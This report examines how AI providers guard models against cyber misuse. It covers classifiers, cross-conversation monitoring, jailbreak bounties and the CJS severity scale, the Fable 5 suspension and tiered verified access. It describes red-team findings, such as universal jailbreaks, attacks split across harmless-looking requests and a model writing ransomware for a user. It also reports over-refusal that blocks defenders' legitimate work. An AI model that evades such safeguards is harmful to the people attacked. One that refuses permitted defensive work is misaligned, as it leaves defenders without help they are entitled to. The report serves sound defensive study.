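The base-rate arithmetic supports this approach. If 1 in 100 requests from a group of suspicious accounts is malicious, instead of 1 in 10,000, about 49% of the blocks made by the classifier in the worked example would be correct, with the same error rates. A strict threshold for this group therefore blocks far fewer honest requests for each malicious one it stops, and ordinary users keep the looser threshold.

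The approach depends on how accurately the provider assesses each account. OpenAI's list of warning signs includes repeated attempts to chain exploits and large-scale searches for flaws, which a diligent security researcher might also make. OpenAI admits that judging whole accounts is a coarse method and may penalise valuable defensive work. It may invite users who do such work to apply for verified access. A new account has no history to judge, and an attacker who takes over someone else's account inherits its good record.

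When a deployer attaches an identifier for each end user, OpenAI can restrict one person instead of the whole app.

### From single messages to whole conversations

Classifiers that examine one message at a time can miss an attack split into harmless-looking parts. A question about a network's layout, a request to tidy up a script and a request to explain an error message are each ordinary system administration, but together they may reveal an intrusion. In its analysis of threats to Astra, OpenAI assesses risk at the level of an entire operation because users can combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools.

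Astra's safeguards use more context from across conversations than those of earlier models, although OpenAI specifically mentions this wider monitoring only for high-risk users. The system must also link related requests, which OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions cannot always do. When API requests carry no lasting conversation identifier, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot reconstruct the whole task or pause it automatically. Anthropic now requires 30-day data retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

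*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic also has Claude review its own conversations. After each response, the system adds a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation so far. Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should look at the conversation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

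On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, 10 million harmless conversations would produce about 100,000 false flags. False flags do less damage here than in a system that blocks requests, because self-assessment comes after the response and reviewers can start with the most urgent cases.

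The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't account for misuse that both missed. A user who persuades the model that a harmful task is legitimate may also persuade it when it acts as the reviewer. Even so, Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not found.

Checking an entire task also gives the system more chances to make a mistake, which may help explain OpenAI's warning about interruptions to long-running tasks. If each step of a 100-step task had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and any alarm stopped the task, nearly one in ten harmless tasks would end early.

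## How bypasses are found, rated and fixed

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it said that developers can probably never make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Providers therefore try to find bypasses before attackers do, and to repair their safeguards quickly when someone else finds one first. They also have to decide which bypasses matter. In June 2026, a disagreement about one bypass took Fable 5 offline for 19 days.

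### The repair cycle

Providers start by red-teaming their own safeguards. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards. Providers automate part of this testing. OpenAI, for example, used automated attackers to write jailbreak prompts against its earlier models. Government testers, paid researchers and other companies' security teams also look for bypasses before and after release.

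When a report comes in, the provider reproduces the bypass, judges how serious it is and chooses a fix. Training a classifier to recognise one technique is quick, but a variation of that technique may still work. If the bypass exposes a flaw in the design, the provider may have to rebuild part of the system.

After fixing a bypass, the provider runs regression tests, repeating old attacks against each new version because a later change can undo the fix. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts can be used for this. The provider also has to rerun harmless requests, since a patch can block legitimate work along with the bypass.

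Fixes are most urgent when attackers already have the technique. Anthropic said in June that it was creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, it promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

A technique that works on one company's model may work on another's. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*, its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks. How much they use the agreement is not public.

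### Who can report a bypass, and who gets paid

Software companies have long run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Bounties for jailbreaks are rarer and more secretive. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty and runs private campaigns on particular harms. One of these covers biology but not hacking. In July, OpenAI (2026) made it permanent and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, to $50,000.

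Anthropic opened a channel on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where people can report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It pays nothing for reports, but its terms are unusually open, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the findings once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. By contrast, participants in Anthropic's bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks may not discuss even repaired jailbreaks without the company's consent.

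Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the cyber channel followed the government's action against Fable 5. Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks. In October 2025 he sent SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

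Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it relies on the feedback buttons in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could complain about a single answer but not describe a jailbreak method. They also dispute Google's reasoning, because some defences can learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

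According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has acknowledged that a malicious researcher may prefer to sell a jailbreak on the black market if legitimate channels don't pay well.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the less restricted version, to trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The US government then learned of the researchers' report.

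On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models, restricting access for foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The controls took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Bove adds, citing Politico, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

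Anthropic accepted that the bypass worked but disputed its importance. It found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws when given the same material. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had unlocked routine defensive work and none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

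On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July. Access through the cloud hosts was to follow as quickly as possible.

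The main technical change was the stricter classifier aimed at the Amazon technique. Anthropic says that in the few cases that still get through, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

Anthropic also promised the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will assign staff to work with the testers, tell officials about significant jailbreaks, and let them test the fixes. Lutnick's letter of 30 June, quoted in Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*, records an agreement to "proactively detect and address security risks".

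Anthropic's comparison with other models is good evidence about the software flaws described in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have got the model to do. Anthropic also did not explain how much help it gave the other models, and finding a flaw in a large program is harder than confirming one when told where to look. The government had to act on what attackers might do with the technique, when the model had been in public use for three days and there was no agreed way to measure the danger.

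### What government testers have found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both versions were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary, not a published CAISI assessment, but the Commerce Department had just restricted the model and then allowed it back.

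CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute had already spent more than a year attacking Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several weaknesses they found, including universal jailbreaks, while testing models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before and after release. Anthropic patched some weaknesses individually, but one universal jailbreak evaded its standard detection so thoroughly that the company restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack. The testers also built a system that automatically refined a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

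The testers had far more help than an ordinary attacker would. Anthropic gave them early versions of the safeguards, models with and without protection, internal documents and the classifiers' scores, which showed how close each attempt had come to succeeding. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how fast a criminal would find the same weaknesses, but testing with this much access is a good way to find them before release.

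The UK institute had similar success against OpenAI. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks worked on long agent tasks and did not appear to make the model worse at hacking. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them. Since every round turned up a new universal jailbreak, the repairs seem to have closed particular holes but left others open.

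The institute later tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on its Zero Energy network with the cyber safeguards off, so those results do not show how well the safeguards resist bypasses.

Private testers have compared companies directly. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while the testers did not reliably jailbreak Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Grid the Grey's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* likewise reports that participants in an external bug bounty lasting more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

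A model that withstands such a test can still be broken. A few days after FAR.AI published its results, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The leaderboard still shows a large gap between companies, and an attacker who only needs a capable model can choose the one with the weakest safeguards.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

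Within days of Fable 5's return, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to grade jailbreaks. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

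A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools or weaker models can do the same | The model works at expert level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many distinct tasks and targets the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
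| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter has kept it secret | It is already public, or easy to find |

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns expertise in using language models. A jailbreak could help a skilled intruder greatly but still take weeks of patient prompting. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain because only an expert can sort the good exploits from the bad ones.

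Call the four scores *c*, *b*, *w* and *d*, in the order of the table. If *c* is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, whatever the other scores would have been. Otherwise the grader adds them up and looks up the level for the total, which becomes a minimum:

final level ≥ level for (*c* + *b* + *w* + *d*)

Reviewers may set the final level above this floor but not below it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: a single output that is dangerous enough by itself, a jailbreak that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes much worse when combined with other known weaknesses.

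In *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Mitchell (2026) reports examples from Anthropic that cover the whole scale. A harmless demonstration of a database attack, of a kind found in common tutorials, rates CJS-0, while a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4.

A drawback of adding the scores is that a high score on one axis can offset a low score on another. A widely shared trick that gives attackers only a little help can get the same total as a secret technique that gives them a lot. Reviewers can raise the secret technique's rating, but the floor prevents them from lowering the trick's rating.

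### The same behaviour, scored before and after

Anthropic applies the scale to hypothetical cases involving Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software, at different dates. In two of these cases, a jailbroken model finds the flaw in December 2021, when nothing else can. Capability gain is therefore above zero, which means the other three axes count and the jailbreak receives a serious rating.

In another case, a jailbroken present-day model finds the same flaw. Every scanner now detects that flaw, so the capability gain is zero, scoring stops, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The rating would be the same even if the prompt were public and worked every time.

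The December 2021 case also shows why reviewers need the power to raise a level. If the technique could find only Log4Shell, it would score zero for breadth, lowering its total. But an unknown critical flaw in software that runs almost everywhere is Anthropic's example of an output that can justify a higher level by itself.

Attackers can still use Log4Shell against an unpatched server. It scores zero today because an intruder no longer needs a jailbroken model to find such a server.

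A jailbreak's rating can therefore become too high or too low if the company grades it only once. Its capability gain falls as rival and open-weight models improve, and its discoverability rises if the technique leaks.

The Amazon bypass shows that a government's view of a bypass can differ greatly from its rating on this measure. If less capable models could do everything in the report, the bypass added little or no capability and would probably have rated CJS-0. Yet it led to the suspension of two models. An agreed scale might have let the company and the department argue about a specific score, but it would not have settled whether to judge a technique by what it had produced so far or by what it might produce next.

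### Whether the industry has a common scale

Security teams rank software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes Anthropic's proposal for rating jailbreaks as explicitly modelled on CVSS. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, had built a similar score before Anthropic and uses it to sort the hundreds of reports it receives each month.

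OpenAI was not among the partners Anthropic named, but it had said separately that it was working with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum on a shared understanding of cyber threats. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the Forum proposed its own CVSS-style rating system in November 2026. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's four axes.

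A body that includes OpenAI has proposed a common scale. Its value will depend on whether members use it to grade real reports and reach similar grades.

### Whether a company can grade its own failures

Anthropic's draft explains how to score a jailbreak but does not require the company to use outside scorers or publish the result. The floor stops reviewers from lowering a rating after it is calculated, but it does not guard against a low score on one of the axes. Capability gain is the most important axis because a zero there ends the process.

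Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies have reason to give bypasses low severity scores. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, and admitting to a universal jailbreak undermines that claim. Fear of lawsuits may also discourage them from keeping a record of known dangers. In Gleave's experience, even when an established testing organisation reports a problem, developers listen but dispute its severity, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't guarantee that they will.

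Disputes about severity can also start over what counts as a jailbreak. When a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the demonstration did not qualify. Anthropic reserves the term for a bypass that gets past the core safeguards and gives meaningful help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack. Overcoming the model's own refusals is not enough under this definition, because separate classifiers still guard the most dangerous areas. The distinction is technically reasonable, and it also reduces the number of failures the company has to report.

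Secrecy creates a further conflict of interest. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability, so a strict non-disclosure agreement can lower a jailbreak's rating. The lower score is fair if nobody else has found the technique, but the agreement makes it harder for outsiders to check this or the other scores.

It helps to keep the developer involved because it can start a repair at once and knows what its model can do without safeguards, which a grader needs to know to judge what a jailbreak has unlocked. Outsiders can learn this too with enough access. The two government institutes worked with unprotected models and internal documents, so a developer's inside knowledge is no reason for it to be the only judge.

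Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading rules and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. They also want a company's leaders to have to approve any decision to overrule the expert and count it in published statistics. In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, alert every affected company and government body at once, and allow publication after a limited time for repairs. The CERT Coordination Center in the United States has done much of this for ordinary software since 1988. In July, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to the centre, but it depends on developers choosing to take part.

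Outside checks are still patchy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers on their safety practices, found that developers' published frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits, though it credits Anthropic with committing to third-party audits. Microsoft, one of the companies helping to draft the CJS scale, calls in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) for independent assessment alongside developers' own tests, and for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release.

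## Verified access for security professionals

A penetration tester and an intruder can send a model the same request, so verified access depends on checking the person. Before loosening the safeguards, a provider checks the applicant's identity, what security work they do and how well they protect their accounts.

Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares this with the know-your-customer rules that banks follow. Banks identify customers before opening an account, learn what their normal activity looks like, and look harder at riskier customers. AI providers likewise check identity, watch for unusual requests, and review offensive security work more closely. But a bank usually knows who receives a payment, while an AI provider often cannot tell who owns the computer an agent is connecting to, so it has to trust that the member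 has the owner's permission.

### From invited partners to open applications

Anthropic at first chose the members itself. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic wanted to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

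In the same month, Anthropic opened the original Cyber Verification Program to applications from security professionals. The program had a single level of access. Anthropic stopped blocking approved members' dual-use work on its Opus and Sonnet models but still prohibited uses such as writing ransomware.

Glasswing added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries in June. They included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The article also cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access.

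OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, was running by April. Classifiers blocked approved defenders less often when they used the company's general models. In May OpenAI added GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model, as a limited preview for people who protect critical infrastructure. In August it introduced two tiers under the name Daybreak, and by September it had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces.

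On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing and its older verification programme into one with three tiers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its generally available models block most cyber work, and argues that defenders need the most capable tools too.

### Anthropic's three tiers

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
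|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, imitating real attackers, writing exploits and offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Intended members | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, bug bounty hunters, independent researchers | Penetration-testing firms and companies' own red teams | Teams that test systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks |
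| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews now take longer | None |

Members of every tier can use the same models, including Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5. The tier only determines which cyber safeguards apply. An independent researcher with Defense Access can therefore use a Mythos model, whereas in April only about 50 organisations could. Safeguards in other fields, such as biology, are the same in every tier.

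Anthropic tested the safeguards at each access tier on CyScenarioBench, a set of multistage offensive operations. According to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, the safeguards for ordinary users blocked the first prompt every time. The Defense Access safeguards blocked 46 of 50 trials. The Red Team Access safeguards blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50, the same success rate as with no safeguards.

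In this test, the classifiers gave no protection against a Red Team member. If a criminal gets into that tier, Anthropic has to rely mainly on vetting members and monitoring their accounts. The classifiers still block some acts in real time, such as deploying ransomware or damaging physical equipment.

In all three tiers, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction, physical damage, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. The last rule mostly catches careless users, because a competent attacker would not state their intent.

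### What applicants have to prove

For Defense Access, an individual needs a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work and accept the programme's terms.

Red Team applicants need evidence that offensive testing is their real job, and Anthropic asks for different evidence from different kinds of applicant:

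- A company's own red team provides proof of a mature security programme, such as a current security certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It also names the team's leader and shows the testers' qualifications or previous work.
- An established testing firm needs one recognised credential, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a published flaw.
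- A smaller firm without such a credential must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. It also supplies a recent report, contract or client reference.
- A government red team names its leader and shows its testers' qualifications or previous work.

Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they are authorised to test critical systems and explain which tasks they cannot do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify an applicant. Anthropic and the US government review each application together. Glasswing members moved into this tier without a new review for current models.

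Members also have to secure their accounts. Defense members must use multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password, and replace API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, they can no longer use long-lived API keys, and their login method must resist phishing, so that a fake login page cannot capture their credentials.

Red Team members need phishing-resistant logins, company accounts, devices that the organisation controls, limits on outgoing network connections, and background checks on staff. They must turn off all API keys in Anthropic's developer console. Specialized members also need a single company-wide login system and centrally managed devices with malware protection.

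Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check itself, such as an entry in a public register, and usually doesn't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot. But applicants only have to attest to the security controls, and in-house and government red teams only have to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic can therefore establish that a red team exists without knowing whether the owner of a system it later targets has agreed to the test.

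Membership covers work on an organisation's own systems, and serving customers requires separate approval. Members must also accept data retention by default.

A provider can still turn down a genuine security team. Anthropic considers the laws where an organisation operates and the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities or that a government could compel access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. OpenAI, by contrast, lists defence and law enforcement organisations among Daybreak's existing users.

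### What OpenAI's programme unlocks

OpenAI showed the effect of verified access in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) by publishing responses to two linked requests, each answered at two access levels.

| Request | GPT-5.5, ordinary access | GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write and document a demonstration exploit for a published flaw | Blocked, or refused with an offer of defensive help | Wrote the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on | Not shown |
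| Use the exploit on a named live system | Not shown | Refused, and offered to help check for the flaw without exploiting it | Built a tool to attack live targets and used it to break into a test service |

A company can use an exploit for a published flaw to test whether its fix worked, so OpenAI treated the first request as defensive once it had verified the user. Attacking a live system required the more specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. The second prompt contained no evidence that the user had permission to attack the named system, so the safety of the model's answer depended on OpenAI having chosen a trustworthy user.

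The August expansion made a similar distinction. Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends for most defenders, gives members general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level safeguards that screen cyber requests, though the models' trained refusals remain. Daybreak Red offers specialised models for authorised vulnerability research, exploit validation and security testing. At the August launch, the newest of these was GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI had trained further to find unknown flaws, combine exploits and refuse less often.

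OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed requests for advanced offensive work, such as bypassing logins or gaining higher privileges on a computer.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
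| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer safeguards made almost no difference to these requests, because Sol's training still led it to refuse them. OpenAI had to retrain the model to change that. The test did not cover Blue's intended work, such as malware analysis and incident response, so it provides little evidence of how useful Blue is for those tasks. The figures also measure willingness to answer, so a completed request may not have produced a working exploit.

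The specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, did better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits in one benchmark, but worse at finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to the model's shorter reports. Sol also scored higher on the standard version of ExploitBench. Much of the benefit to Red members is therefore that the model refuses less. OpenAI now has a newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, which appears in a benchmark comparison on the page for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

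In return for looser safeguards, OpenAI verifies members' identities, monitors their use, restricts them to approved purposes and has them sign legal attestations. Since 1 September it has required individual members to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device that a remote attacker cannot copy. It also urges members who use Codex to turn on automatic review, which examines an agent's riskier actions before they run. Automatic review is meant for cases the identity checks do not address, where an honest member's agent attacks something it was never told to attack.

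Google was a launch partner in Glasswing, which gave it access to Anthropic's model for its own defensive work. Under the policy for its own models, Google may make exceptions to its bans, but the policy does not describe any tiers or how a security professional can apply.

### What the safeguards cost defenders

Incident responders have to study malicious code and work out how an exploit succeeded, so their requests can look like an attacker's. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) is named for the time defenders lose when safeguards meant for the general public block their work. Bianco writes for Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco.

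Bianco's main example is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July. When Hugging Face investigated, its usual hosted model refused to help with the forensic analysis. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which delayed its response. Hosting open-weight models is Hugging Face's business, and he points out that most organisations could not have switched so quickly.

Attackers can start with a model that refuses less often. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) tested models on 1,849 prompts asking for help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model broke the testers' rules 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model stayed below 16% and the best two stayed below 1%. These results support Bianco's point about unequal restrictions, but they also show that hosted models resist most such requests. The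 paper also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure, since most people who ask for security help are defenders.

Bianco recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse and keep a fallback that they control. He argues that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning with hosted models, so defenders who accept a hosted model's restrictions no longer get a better model in return. His argument goes too far for the hardest tasks, where the AI Security Institute could not say whether open models would match the latest hosted ones. It is more convincing for routine forensic work, where an adequate model is more useful than a better one that refuses the task.

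The complaint is widespread, though nobody has measured it well. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported in August that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models, but gave no figures for ordinary defensive work. OpenAI says that even verified researchers using GPT-5.5-Cyber, which completed 57.3% of advanced requests, ran into persistent refusals. Helton was blocked over a much milder request, in which he asked Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in the new settings of a common programming tool.

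Verification also favours large, established organisations. Anthropic offers exploit development through Red Team Access, which independent researchers cannot get, however good their record. A newly founded testing firm may have to wait until it has been registered for a year. Most organisations that use Claude through Bedrock, an Amazon cloud service, cannot join yet either, because Bedrock does not support the human review of flagged traffic that Anthropic normally requires.

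Teams outside the United States face a further uncertainty, because the US government has shown that it can cut them off overnight, and it still helps decide who gets Specialized Access. The June export controls applied to foreign nationals, and American organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide to the export controls, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

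US government agencies were not guaranteed access either. When outsiders got into Mythos Preview in April, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the country's cyber defence agency, did not yet have the model (Tech Brew, 2026).

### How providers have responded

Providers have tried to speed up verification and open it to more people. Anthropic aims to decide Defense applications within two days. Red Team and Specialized applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait, and rejected applicants can try again after seven days. Helton was approved under the earlier programme within a few days, and the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) described a route to access that took three hours.

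Two days, though quick for an application, is a long wait for a company under attack. Verified access would have solved Hugging Face's problem only if the company had joined beforehand, and a security team may not discover that it needs this access until a model refuses to help.

OpenAI also committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). It aimed for defenders to use the subsidised access within six months. Water and electricity companies, local governments, community banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers have priority. The programme starts in the United States, and OpenAI plans to extend it to partner countries.

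The subsidy addresses the complaint about small teams better than the one about foreign teams. Many water companies could not otherwise afford a frontier model or someone to run it. But a subsidy doesn't help an honest applicant who fails verification. Most of the commitment also appears to consist of OpenAI's own services, so it may cost OpenAI well under $1 billion.

Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. In October, Anthropic (2026) also introduced free, regular scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to help protect the control systems of power grids, water systems and transport networks.

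Providers can also reach more defenders by giving them a model's findings without giving them the model. Claude Security, for example, uses Mythos to scan a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. The customer cannot tell Mythos to write an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that direct access is the riskiest kind, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Restricting the output lowers that risk and lets Anthropic serve companies that have not been through the full vetting. This approach suits routine scanning, but an incident responder with unfamiliar malware needs to ask questions that the product's designers did not anticipate.

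Early results show that access helps defenders find flaws. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic considers this an undercount because the figure comes from a survey of only some partners.

Repairs are much slower. Todd cites a separate analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, who looked at 26,153 findings that Anthropic had reported. Only 2,736 had reached Anthropic's public disclosure list, which marked 202 as fixed. The list and the survey cover different flaws, and fixes can take time to appear, so these numbers do not give the repair rate for Glasswing as a whole. Still, they suggest that wider access will help less if nobody has time to check and repair what the models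 find. Anthropic says that Glasswing has not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

### How the gate can fail

An attacker could apply with a false identity or invented credentials. A photo ID check makes this harder, but a criminal can use a real person's documents or recruit someone with a clean record. For Red Team Access, an impostor would also have to fake or take over a company with a history of security work. Defense Access is the most exposed tier because it is open to individuals and the target for a decision is two days. However, its safeguards blocked most of Anthropic's offensive test.

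Helton thought that the checks in April were weak, but he was a genuine security researcher, so his approval does not show that Anthropic let in an impostor. More troublingly, he reports that Claude Code wrote ransomware for him on Opus 4.7, although Anthropic had told him that he still could not use Claude for this. His account does not establish whether the ransomware would have worked in a real attack. It does show that the programme's rules can still ban a use that the technical safeguards no longer reliably block. Anthropic has since replaced that version of the programme.

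An approved member can also turn dishonest, or use its access on a system it has no permission to test. Application checks cannot rule this out, because Anthropic relies on a red team's word that each target's owner has agreed. Background checks reduce the risk a little. Once a member is approved, the provider has to detect misuse from the account's traffic.

Honest members can lose control of their accounts, and each additional user gives an attacker another target. Suppose every account had an independent 1% chance per year of being taken over. If a team has *n* accounts, the chance of losing at least one is:

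1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each account has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 22% for 25 accounts and about 53% for 75. The 1% is invented, and accounts in one company are not independent, since they share the same systems. But the calculation shows why Anthropic limits the number of users in the tiers with the loosest safeguards. Phishing-resistant logins reduce the risk for each account, and short-lived API keys limit how long a stolen key works.

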